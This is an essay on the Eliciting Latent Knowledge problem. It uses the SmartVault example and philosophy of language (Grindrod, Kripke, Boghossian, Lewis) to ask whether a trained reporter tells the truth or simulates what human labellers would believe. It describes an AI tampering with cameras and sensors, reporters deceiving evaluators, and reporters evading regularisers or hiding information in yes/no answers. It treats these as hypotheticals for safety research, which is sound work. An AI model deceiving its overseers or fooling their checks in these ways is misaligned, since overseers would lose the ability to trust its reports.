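Training on human feedback makes the difference clearer. Williams argues that it gives a language model a task beyond prediction, because raters reward answers for being honest and helpful, not merely likely. This is a reason to expect the model's states to be about the world. But a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one will reward both, so the same training also creates an incentive to tell raters what they would believe.

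### What does a reporter's "yes" mean?

The discussion so far assumes that "yes" has its ordinary English meaning, whichever reporter produces it. Friedl and colleagues also assume this when they stipulate that the system and its developers share a language in which every question and answer refers unambiguously to a variable. But philosophers disagree about whether a language model's output means anything.

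*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) argues that a model's output can be meaningful even if the model has no mental states with content. Grindrod doubts that training on prediction alone could produce such states, because a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression referred to anything would presumably predict that language just as well. Grindrod does not think later fine-tuning gives models such states either, since most of the ability that makes people wonder whether these models mean anything comes from the earlier training.

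But words already have meanings in a community, and Grindrod argues that a model can use them with those meanings. One version of the argument draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished "producers" of a naming practice from its "consumers". Producers deal directly with the thing named and add to what the community knows about it, while consumers receive that information and use the name, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers that can never be producers. Another version draws on Ruth Millikan, who holds that a word's meaning depends on why people have kept reproducing it. In her view, declarative sentences survive because they often give hearers true beliefs, and a particular sentence inherits this function from its ancestors, whatever is in the speaker's mind. An ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence has no such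 ancestry, but a language model's sentence does, because the model learned from a long record of people using those words for those purposes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply in effect that inherited meaning is not enough, because the speaker's intentions determine which meaning a word has when it is used. Suppose Sita believes that an animal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, which suggests that "bat" meant what she intended. They extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. They argue that a language model has no suitable intentions. Its training concerns tokens at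 every stage, so if it has any implicit beliefs, they are about statistical relations among tokens.

One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (list of numbers) whether the word refers to the animal or the equipment. This is true of the initial vector, but, as Grindrod explains, a transformer then replaces it with vectors that depend on the surrounding words. These vectors can therefore reflect which sense fits the context, although this does not amount to the model intending that sense.

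They also imagine a community that produces exactly the same texts as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters and outputs, so the parameters alone don't determine what the outputs mean. Grindrod can accept that, because on both of Grindrod's accounts meaning depends partly on the history of the words. The disagreement is about whether using a word with its public meaning requires an intention to do so. Evans thought it did, mainly because some words have several meanings. Grindrod's version of the account drops that requirement.

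Both papers hold that a model trained only on prediction has no mental states about the world, yet they reach opposite conclusions about its sentences. So we can't determine what a model's words mean from what its states are about unless we also have a theory of language.

On Grindrod's view, "yes" in reply to the owner's question means that the diamond is on the pedestal, whether a translator or a simulator produced it. If a fake is there, the simulator's "yes" is false, and a developer cannot make it true by reinterpreting it as a report of what people would think. This is clearest for a reporter built on a language model, because a reporter that had learned only to match "yes" and "no" labels to vault footage would have a much weaker connection to the history of those words. And if a model produces meaningful sentences but has no beliefs, its answers can be true or false but not honest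 or dishonest, since it has no beliefs for them to match. The goal of ELK is honesty, so meaningful output would not be enough to make sense of the problem.

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the reporter's "yes" is neither true nor false. The owner gives it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can still gain knowledge this way, and they recommend the interpretation likely to be most informative, such as taking "bat" to mean the animal when a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly.

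This advice is hard to follow in the vault, because the owner must already know which reporter is answering. With a direct translator, the owner does best to take "yes" to mean that the diamond is there. That interpretation misleads the owner if the reporter is a human simulator and the fake is good enough. It would be safer to take "yes" to mean "a person who watched this would think the diamond is there", which is correct but tells the owner little. Denying that the output has meaning therefore removes the charge of dishonesty, but the owner still has to find out which reporter is answering.

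### How one question depends on the other

The text-or-world question comes first because a direct translator needs states about the world to translate. If the predictor has no states about the diamond, no way of training the reporter can produce a direct translator for questions about the diamond. If it does have them, training could produce either a direct translator or a human simulator.

If a reporter is a direct translator about the diamond, then the predictor represents the diamond. If the reporter is a human simulator, some part of the system represents people, but the predictor may or may not represent the diamond.

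All of this applies to each subject separately. A single language model might have states about capital cities but only word patterns for diamonds. It could then be a direct translator for questions about Canberra and have nothing to translate for questions about the vault.

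## Can training data decide which reporter is learned?

Suppose the SmartVault's developers collect 1,000 training cases. Each has a plan, the footage, and a label recording a person's answer to "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" In every case the footage shows what happened, and every label is right. Suppose also that the predictor has states about the diamond, so that a direct translator is possible. The direct translator and the human simulator both match all 1,000 labels, so they have zero loss.

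Now suppose that in ten night-time cases a thief left a glass paperweight on the pedestal and the labellers mistook it for the diamond, so those ten labels are wrong. The predictor represents the object as glass, so the translator answers "no" and disagrees with the ten labels. The simulator answers "yes", as the labellers did, and still has zero loss. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong key in ten random cases, neither reporter could have predicted which ones, and both would disagree with all ten labels.

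Finally, the developers try both reporters on 50 new cases in which a perfect fake has replaced the diamond. The predictor can infer the swap from the plan, but a person can't see it in the footage. The translator gets all 50 right and the simulator gets none. But if people label these cases from the footage, every label will be "yes", and the translator will appear to get all 50 wrong.

| Number of answers that disagree | Direct translator | Human simulator |
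|---|---|---|
| With 1,000 labels, all correct | 0 | 0 |
| With 1,000 labels, 10 predictably wrong | 10 | 0 |
| With 1,000 labels, 10 randomly wrong | 10 | 10 |
| With the facts, in 50 cases with perfect fakes | 0 | 50 |
| With people's labels, in the same 50 cases | 50 | 0 |

The top row is a case of what philosophers call underdetermination, where the evidence fits two or more hypotheses equally well. Which reporter training produces then depends on something other than the labels, such as a bias in the learning procedure towards simple reporters.

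A procedure that favours the translator can tolerate a few predictable labelling mistakes, but not many. Suppose it minimises the length of the reporter's description plus its prediction loss, both in bits, and that each reporter gives 99% probability to its answer. Each label that contradicts the translator but matches the simulator adds $\log_2(1/0.01) \approx 6.6$ bits to the translator's loss and almost nothing to the simulator's. Ten such labels in a thousand cases add about 66 bits, so the procedure picks the simulator unless the translator's description is at least 66 bits shorter, which is about the size of eight letters of plain text. Collecting more labels of the same quality increases the simulator's advantage, to about 66,000 bits with a million cases.

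Christiano and colleagues give a similar estimate: if learning the translator takes 10,000 examples, the rate of such errors has to be well below one in 10,000. They are fairly optimistic about achieving this. Developers could count an answer as wrong only when a person finds another answer clearly better, or train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. They could also find the few labels that most influence the result and recheck or discard them. But these measures help only if the learning procedure already favours the translator when the labels are perfect.

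### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of what happens in the vault example. They represent the situation as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for the system's decisions and its score. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means the system has that variable's value when it decides.

In the simplest example, a system reads a weather report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it. Developers can't reward answers according to a fact they don't observe, so the diagram has arrows from the sunshine to the measurements but none directly from the sunshine to the score.

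The theorems concern "robustly capable" systems, which would earn the highest possible expected score however conditions changed. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, and the score depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable system that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Let $Y$ be the variable that a question asks about, $D$ the system's answer, and $o$ the information it has. The answer is truthful if $D = Y$. It is honest if it is the value that the system's own model of the world, $\mathcal{M}^A$, makes most probable:

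$$D = \arg\max_y \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o)$$

A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time makes an honest but untruthful decision when they are wrong. So does a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to settle the question. For such a system, rewarding true answers would mean rewarding honest ones, but only if someone can tell which answers are true.

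In practice an evaluator has to judge the answers. Let $E$ be the evaluator's best guess about $Y$. The system scores 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise, and an evaluation simulator is a system that gives $E$ as its answer. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, under some training conditions,

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid o)$$

In words, the system's information supports one guess about the truth and a different guess about the evaluator's verdict, as in the paperweight cases.

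Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Such a system earns the highest expected score, so it must answer with the evaluator's most probable verdict, even where this differs from the most probable truth. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that it must also have a nearly correct model of the world. In those cases, it therefore assigns a higher probability to the true value than to the one it gives, which makes its answer dishonest. A less capable system might share the evaluator's mistake, and its wrong answers would then be honest.

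The theorem's conditions come from Richens and Everitt. It holds for almost all environments in which no single way of answering is best in every circumstance and the answer doesn't influence anything else that affects the score.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, as in the vault example with 1,000 correct labels and 50 fakes. If the training strategy is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable under the training conditions, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing a scoring rule that rewards the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two rules have the same optimal policies throughout training, so a system that always does best by the agreement rule also does best by the truth rule on every training case. An indifferent strategy may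 therefore output this system, which repeats the evaluator's errors under other conditions.

Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, training may output either system. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption and the assumption that the two systems match in training. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce a simulator, and it doesn't cover a strategy that reliably favours one of two equally capable systems.

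In their abstract, they claim more broadly that no feedback-based strategy can guarantee honesty if it "depends only on agent behaviour". But even if a strategy scores only behaviour, its learning algorithm may be biased towards one of two reporters that behave identically in training. Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which neural networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. Such a bias could determine which reporter is learned, but it would help only if the direct translator were the simpler one.

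The theorems also assume that the system's model and the world share the same variables, so they don't address what the system's states refer to. Under that assumption, "Is the diamond there?" is a question about the diamond, and the only uncertainty is whether the system reports that variable or the evaluator's opinion of it. If a state of the predictor could equally well stand for the diamond or for how the camera image will look, the definition of honesty would not determine which answer is honest.

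Economists have found ways to give people an incentive to be honest without knowing what they privately think. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works only because the winner gets the object. ELK requires a system that also answers honestly after training, when no reward depends on the answer.

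### Labels from people who know more

Developers could try to break the tie by including cases where the footage would mislead an observer but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes the diamond is safe. If the developers add 100 cases like this to the original 1,000, a simulator of the observer gets all 100 wrong, while a translator gets them right as long as the predictor detects the trick.

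But a reporter could also match these labels by simulating a more thorough observer, who checks all one hundred weaknesses. A person could understand everything the operator did, so this observer would recognise it. The reporter would still fail if the vault's AI later corrupted the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that no person understands.

People could learn about such effects with help from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that researchers can make these assistants honest, and that the assistants greatly speed up science. But they want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the vault's AI without it, and a network may learn some facts by trial and error with little computation that people could understand only after far more work. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system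 for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. If so, a reporter that simulates people who are as well informed as the available computation allows would match every label and still miss tampering that those people could not understand.

Their most ambitious proposal, imitative generalisation, skips the ordinary process of science and searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People then adopt the new model and use it to label cases. This could bring their understanding up to the predictor's level. But the best model for prediction may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the footage very well without knowing how to answer the original question, so they could not produce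 the labels.

Some entrants in a 2022 Alignment Research Center contest proposed training the reporter on labels from increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly better than any in the training data, who can still be fooled. Marking each label with its evaluator's quality prevents the reporter from imitating a single evaluator for every label, but the reporter may learn only how labels vary with the mark. Its answers for a mark not seen in training could then be arbitrary. Evaluation-Conditioned Training, a recent method of this type by Harris and colleagues, reduced false agreement with users on simple sums from about 48% to 22% on average, though three of nine training runs failed to improve.

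Extra sensors have a related problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers asking what an additional sensor would have shown if someone had installed it. If the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, it would have tampered with that one too, so the correct prediction of its reading would be a false picture of the room.

In each of these cases the labels come from a more capable source, and a simulator of that source fits them perfectly. Each improvement still rules out simulators of less informed people and leaves fewer kinds of tampering that could go unnoticed. But unless the labellers can recognise everything the predictor can, the labels won't rule out every simulator.

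### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't separate the reporters, developers could look at how each one works. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a regulariser, which is a penalty on some feature of the reporter other than its answers:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the labels} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the labels are perfect, both reporters have zero loss on them, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

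Penalizing complexity might favor a translator over a human simulator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while a translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's states. But these rules can get longer as the predictor gets larger and less like a person, while the description of a human being stays the same length. For example, to count the people in a room, a translator might have to work up from physical fields to atoms, molecules, bodies and people. In the Game of Life, it has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the object's size. A simulator only has to store how the inhabitants of that world expect the object to behave, and a description like "moves diagonally" is the same length whether the object has five cells or a million.

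A penalty on computation time might work better. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator still has to compute what a person would infer. This advantage could grow with the predictor, because a larger predictor computes more in advance. But if a single answer depends on a large share of the predictor's nodes, and there are ten trillion of them, reading the relevant ones would take a long time. Simulating human inference may be quicker, at least on the training questions. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter may be able to answer them, as when someone asks for the contents of an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less decisive than the others, and leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage.

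The two reporters also use different parts of the predictor. A simulator needs the finished footage, which the predictor computes last, while a translator can use earlier states. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the rip, because the viewer's conclusion depends on it. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for relying on late states.

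But the order can be reversed. Suppose the robber disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then establish that viewers will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the diamond really is safe. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as either of these is certain, and it would then depend on earlier states than the translator does.

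A simulator can avoid the penalty for working with many different predictors by checking that it is attached to its own predictor. The check requires a description of the predictor, but this can be short even when the predictor is enormous. For example, a simulation of every atom in the vault could follow from a few physical laws, and recognising those laws would add little complexity to the simulator.

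### Catching a simulator by its correlations

Christiano and colleagues' most intricate proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many cases. In their example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over a range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some of the plans include an innocuous-looking step, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, that happens to corrupt the camera's data. For these plans, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People notice the step but don't understand it, so they still expect tampering only 1% of the time.

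For these plans, the translator reports tampering with a probability of 49% and a safe diamond with a probability of 1%, and the two are independent. The simulator infers what happened from the footage, in which the diamond looks safe about half the time. A viewer who sees the diamond there considers it equally likely that someone tampered with the camera or that the vault stopped the robber. Averaged over all the footage, the simulator therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. It gives less than 1% to both being true, compared with about 6% if they were independent. Someone who compared many of its answers might notice that tampering and safety almost exclude each other, although nothing in the vault explains why.

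A penalty on such patterns would catch a plain human simulator, but not a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers and adjusts them to remove suspicious correlations. To adjust them in the right direction, this reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Running the predictor many times to find these errors would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice as large as the human model might reveal many of them, and if the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human model, the reporter could run that model many times and still use less computation than a translator. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large advantage.

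### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to submit better proposals, with awards of $5,000 to $50,000. To win, a proposal had to handle all the counterexamples so far, or show that they rested on impossible assumptions. One of these assumptions was that the vault's AI might connect its cameras and actuators to a simulation so convincing that no later test would reveal anything wrong. The first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end, the organisers had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The largest prizes were $20,000. The judges defeated every prize-winning proposal, but had to make a new assumption each time.

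Several entrants proposed to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a reporter that uses this state only as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random-looking choices. If the footage left a person undecided about whether the diamond was real, this reporter would answer "yes" about half the time. Its answers would vary with the state, but it would say "no" just as often for real diamonds as for fakes.

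The natural fix is to require that the variation carry information. Many entrants suggested training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the answers help. However, a reporter could encode information in its choice of words. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" and checking them for consistency would make this harder, but for some questions either answer would pass the check. Developers could avoid asking about extreme cases, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, but they can't avoid asking about tampering. If people can't tell whether tampering has occurred, "yes" and "no" both fit everything they know, and the reporter could use the choice between them to transmit something else.

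Another prize-winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state barely changes. Consider a series of thefts in which a false screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up in about two milliseconds, between two frames. A translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, but a simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". But a small change in the predictor's state may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" to one of them barely alters the record but could mean that the diamond is gone. A translator's answers would then rightly jump too.

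One proposal is for developers to train a series of gradually more powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise the difference between one reporter and the next. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later adjustment is small. For a very simple predictor, translation may well be the easiest way to answer, and updating a translator slightly may be easier than replacing it with a simulator. But a predictor might acquire a completely new representation of the world, as when a model of the Game of Life that tracks cells begins to track moving objects too. Translating the new representation could require a long addition to the reporter all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's states and simulate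 people for the rest.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's states. Where this is false, an ordinary penalty on complexity or computation might be enough to select the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center doesn't claim that the assumption holds for real systems. It wants a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample matters if its assumption could hold.

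Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing from which it could build such a model, so simulation might be very easy to learn. But the same training could also give it many concepts close to human ones, which would make translation easy to learn too. Which is easier depends on how the model is organised internally, and we can't determine that from its answers to the training questions.

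The Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and that the training loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will really stay put from a prediction that tampering will make it look that way. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's executive director, describes the broader agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment.

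## Is there a fact about which rule a reporter has learned?

When training ends, the SmartVault's developers want to know which rule their reporter learned for answering "Is the diamond on its pedestal?" They will probably assume that there is a definite answer, even if they can't find it. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets out an argument against making the same assumption about people. Kripke draws the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, endorses neither the argument nor the solution that follows it.

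### Plus and quus

Suppose someone has never dealt with a number as large as 57. (The number itself doesn't matter, because everyone has done only finitely many sums.) Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

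Every sum they have done so far, such as 55 + 55 = 110, fits both functions. If they meant quus and want to keep using the word as before, they should answer 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and the sceptic allows them perfect knowledge of their own past behaviour and state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the facts that Kripke considers and rejects. One is that the person once memorised a general instruction for addition. This doesn't help, because the words of the instruction could have quus-like meanings too.

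Kripke argues that a person's dispositions don't determine which function they mean either, even though dispositions cover sums the person has never tried. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. A version of quus that departs from addition only for those numbers fits everything the person is disposed to say. Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If dispositions determined meaning, this person would mean a function for which 28 is the right answer, and would have made no mistake. Kripke adds that meaning addition determines what a person *should* answer, which a disposition to give certain answers does not.

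### Two rules for the vault

A sceptic could make the same argument about the reporter, using two rules:

- **Plain rule:** say "no" if the diamond is gone, and "yes" otherwise.
- **Exception rule:** say "no" if the diamond is gone and a person could notice its loss, and "yes" otherwise.

The exception rule is a simplified human simulator. A full simulator would also answer "no" when the diamond is safe but a faulty camera shows an empty pedestal. Both rules fit all 1,000 correct labels in the developers' training data.

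This might only mean that the developers don't know which rule the reporter learned. The sceptic makes the stronger claim that there is no fact about which rule it learned, so even someone who had examined every weight, activation and training case would not find one.

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a problem about knowledge. An object is "grue" if it is green before some time $t$ and blue thereafter. All the emeralds examined before $t$ fit both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", and Goodman asks why this evidence supports the first prediction and not the second. Nobody doubts that emeralds will have some colour after $t$, and anyone who waits can see which. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) pairs Goodman's riddle with Kripke's problem as two ways of asking what fixes a rule. But "grue" raises Kripke's problem only if we ask what makes the *word*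 "green" mean green and not grue, and examining more emeralds would not settle that.

Examples about neural networks can blur this difference. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) cites Kripke when it discusses a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network might conform to a rule about ears (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) or to one about pupils (slitted for cats, round for dogs). If every cat in the pictures has both pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network's answers fit both rules. But the two rules would classify a floppy-eared cat with slitted pupils differently, so this example is closer to Goodman's riddle than to Kripke's.

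### What the weights settle

A trained network has more complete dispositions than a person. Lewis (1983) notes in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that someone who faces a hard enough sum may give up instead of adding or quadding. But a network returns an output for every input it can take. Its weights, arithmetic and method of choosing an answer together determine that output, or at least the probability of each possible output.

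Training therefore settles how the reporter treats undetectable tampering. It might say "yes" in all 50 cases with perfect fakes. The developers may be unable to find this out, because they can't build or recognise such cases, but it would still be a fact. So even if Kripke's sceptic is right, there is an answer to the owner's practical question of whether the reporter will say "yes" when the diamond is gone.

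Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They found that models added almost perfectly up to the number of digits they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Of six remedies from the literature, many moved the limit, some a long way, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues say the plus/quus problem predicts this, but Kripke's argument doesn't predict any such failure. It would apply just as well to a model that added thousand-digit numbers perfectly, because there are always longer numbers. The sceptic can accept Barman and colleagues' results and still ask whether the models were adding and made mistakes, or were correctly following a rule that departs from addition at a certain length.

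The same doubt arises if the reporter outputs "no" for 47 of the 50 fakes and "yes" for the other three. These outputs are consistent with its having learned the plain rule and made three mistakes, or having learned a rule with an exception for cases like those three and made no mistakes.

It is also unclear which of a machine's limits to ignore. Kripke considers whether a person might mean addition the way an adding machine adds. But a real machine has finitely many parts, and they can break. It adds only if we ignore its breakdowns, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer meant it to do.

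Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, defends some idealisations of this sort. Nobody could survive a trip to Alpha Centauri, but it may still be true that anyone who did would call the horses there "horses". Laws about ideal gases are also useful, although no real gas is ideal. Other idealisations are plainly illegitimate. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. Boghossian admits that we have no systematic account of which idealisations are allowed, but thinks it is up to Kripke to show that the ones needed here are not allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian was less willing to accept such idealisations by 2015. Adding the very largest numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but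 nobody would conclude from this that an ordinary person has the potential to be world champion.

Running a reporter's same weights on a more reliable chip seems to be a harmless idealization, like the ideal gas. Enlarging the network so it can take in a year of footage is more like enlarging the tortoise, because there are many ways to do it and they might produce different answers about the same theft.

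Finally, whether a reporter's answer is a mistake depends on which of two rules we judge it by. The intended rule is the one the developers wanted, presumably the plain rule. The learned rule is the one the reporter's own workings implement, if there is such a rule. A reporter that answers "yes" to all 50 fakes breaks the intended rule 50 times but may follow its learned rule every time.

The sceptic can question the developers' intentions too. They have said "the diamond is gone" only when somebody could notice that it was gone, so the sceptic can ask what makes their words mean the plain rule and not the exception rule. If the argument works, it works against everyone, and its conclusion is very hard to accept. Boghossian points out that if every statement of the form "this sentence means that p" were false, no sentence would have a meaning, and a sentence without a meaning can't be false.

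### Ideal conditions

Some philosophers keep the appeal to dispositions but count only those that a person has in good conditions. On a dark night, someone may call a cow a "horse". If the word meant whatever they were disposed to apply it to, it would mean "horse or cow". So these philosophers look for conditions $O$ that rule out mistakes. For a subject $S$ and a concept $R$,

$$O \rightarrow (S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is } R \;\rightarrow\; x \text{ is } R)$$

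Boghossian argues that nobody can specify $O$ without already using the notion of content. People's judgments depend on their other beliefs. Someone may take a currawong for a magpie because they think magpies look like that, or because the Pope said it was a magpie and they trust the Pope. Endlessly many beliefs could lead to this mistake. To exclude them all, the theory would have to specify which states are beliefs with those contents, which is what it was meant to explain.

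The problem is more direct for the reporter, because the plain rule and the exception rule agree in what would seem to be its ideal conditions: a well-lit vault, a working camera and a thief who hides nothing. The reporter's answers there can't show which rule it follows, and dismissing its other answers as mistakes would assume that it follows the plain one.

Jared Warren's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, handles this case better. Warren counts a situation as normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with the person's thinking. A person means addition if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as they answer more questions. A perfect fake doesn't interfere with how the network works, so a vault with a fake counts as normal. If one vault in twenty has a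 fake, a reporter with the exception rule departs from the plain rule in one case in twenty, however many cases it answers, so the ratio doesn't tend towards zero. By this test, the reporter hasn't learned the plain rule, which seems right.

The encyclopedia objects that someone steadily disposed to give the sum might still mean a quus-like function and keep getting it wrong. Warren would have to rule this out without mentioning what the person means. This is a serious objection to a theory of what meaning consists in, but it matters less to an owner who wants to know what the reporter will say about a fake.

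### The labellers as a community

Another reply is that correctness depends on other people. Crispin Wright once held that a person uses a word correctly if they use it as their community is disposed to. Boghossian objects that whole communities share mistakes. If one person takes a cow for a horse on a dark night, so will 17,000 people with the same eyesight. On Wright's view, "horse" would again mean "horse or cow".

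If the reporter's community is the people who label its training data, this view supports the human simulator. The labellers all say "yes" to the perfect fakes, so on this view "yes" is the correct answer and the translator's "no" is a mistake.

In the solution Kripke describes, the community has a different role. Its members may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. To labellers who see a diamond on the screen, a translator's "no" might look as bizarre as answering 5 to 68 + 57. Guardo's *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* gives up correctness altogether and treats meaning as agreement in dispositions. By that measure, too, the simulator matches the labellers more closely than the translator does.

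The developers could respond by counting only the labels people give when they are reliable. Boghossian considers the same repair for addition, where Jones must agree with me in conditions where I add reliably. But then the reference to me is redundant, because Jones only has to give the sum. Likewise, requiring a reporter to agree with the labellers only when they are right about the diamond is the same as requiring it to be right about the diamond.

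A better defence of the community is that its members correct one another. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, whom others continue to correct, with a model under test, which is judged against a fixed record of past judgements. Training labels are also a fixed record, but the labellers would take back their "yes" if a jeweller examined the stone the next day and found that it was glass. If the community's standard includes these later corrections, the translator's "no" is correct. But this works only for tampering that somebody could eventually discover. If nobody ever could, the community would never correct itself, and "yes" would remain the correct answer by its standard.

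### Meaning as a basic fact

Boghossian concludes that facts about the contents of thoughts are real but can't be reduced to facts of another kind. Kripke had called a similar suggestion desperate because it leaves the state of meaning addition by "plus" completely mysterious. Boghossian replies that Kripke gives no independent reason to think such states can't exist.

If Boghossian is right, there could be a fact about which rule a reporter has learned, even though no description of its weights and outputs would define it. But the developers would have no new way to discover that fact, or whether the reporter has thoughts at all. Philosophers who take this view of people can also appeal to what people share. Alexander Miller, for example, argues that general facts about human nature all but guarantee that training a person to follow a rule will succeed. The developers can't assume this about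 a network, because they are trying to find out whether it will treat new cases as they would.

Wright later proposed that a person's own best judgement about what they intend determines what they intend. This doesn't help with a reporter, because asking it which rule it follows only produces another answer, and a human simulator would answer with whatever people would believe about which rule it follows.

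### Addition by default

Lewis agrees with the naive reply to the sceptic, which is that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. To support this, Lewis needs an objective difference between properties. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really are alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural, and green is more natural than grue.

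On Lewis's account, a person's states have the contents that the best interpretation gives them. The interpretation must first fit the causes and effects of those states. A state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. But perverse interpretations can fit equally well if one misassignment makes up for another, so Lewis adds a presumption in favour of natural contents. Quaddition is less natural than addition because it is "worse by a disjunction". Someone whose states fit both functions therefore means addition, even if nothing else about them favours it. They could still decide to quadd, but they would have to think or say something that fitted addition badly.

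If everything about a reporter fitted both rules for the vault, the plain rule would be the default interpretation, because the exception rule has an extra clause. But a reporter that says "yes" to all 50 fakes doesn't fit the plain rule well. Lewis also requires interpreters to attribute attitudes that would be reasonable given the subject's history, including false beliefs if it has lived under deceptive conditions. The choice of interpretation therefore depends on why the reporter said "yes". If the fakes fooled the predictor too, the best interpretation may be that the reporter follows the plain rule and is mistaken. If the predictor had inferred the swap, and the reporter could use that information, the exception rule is the better interpretation.

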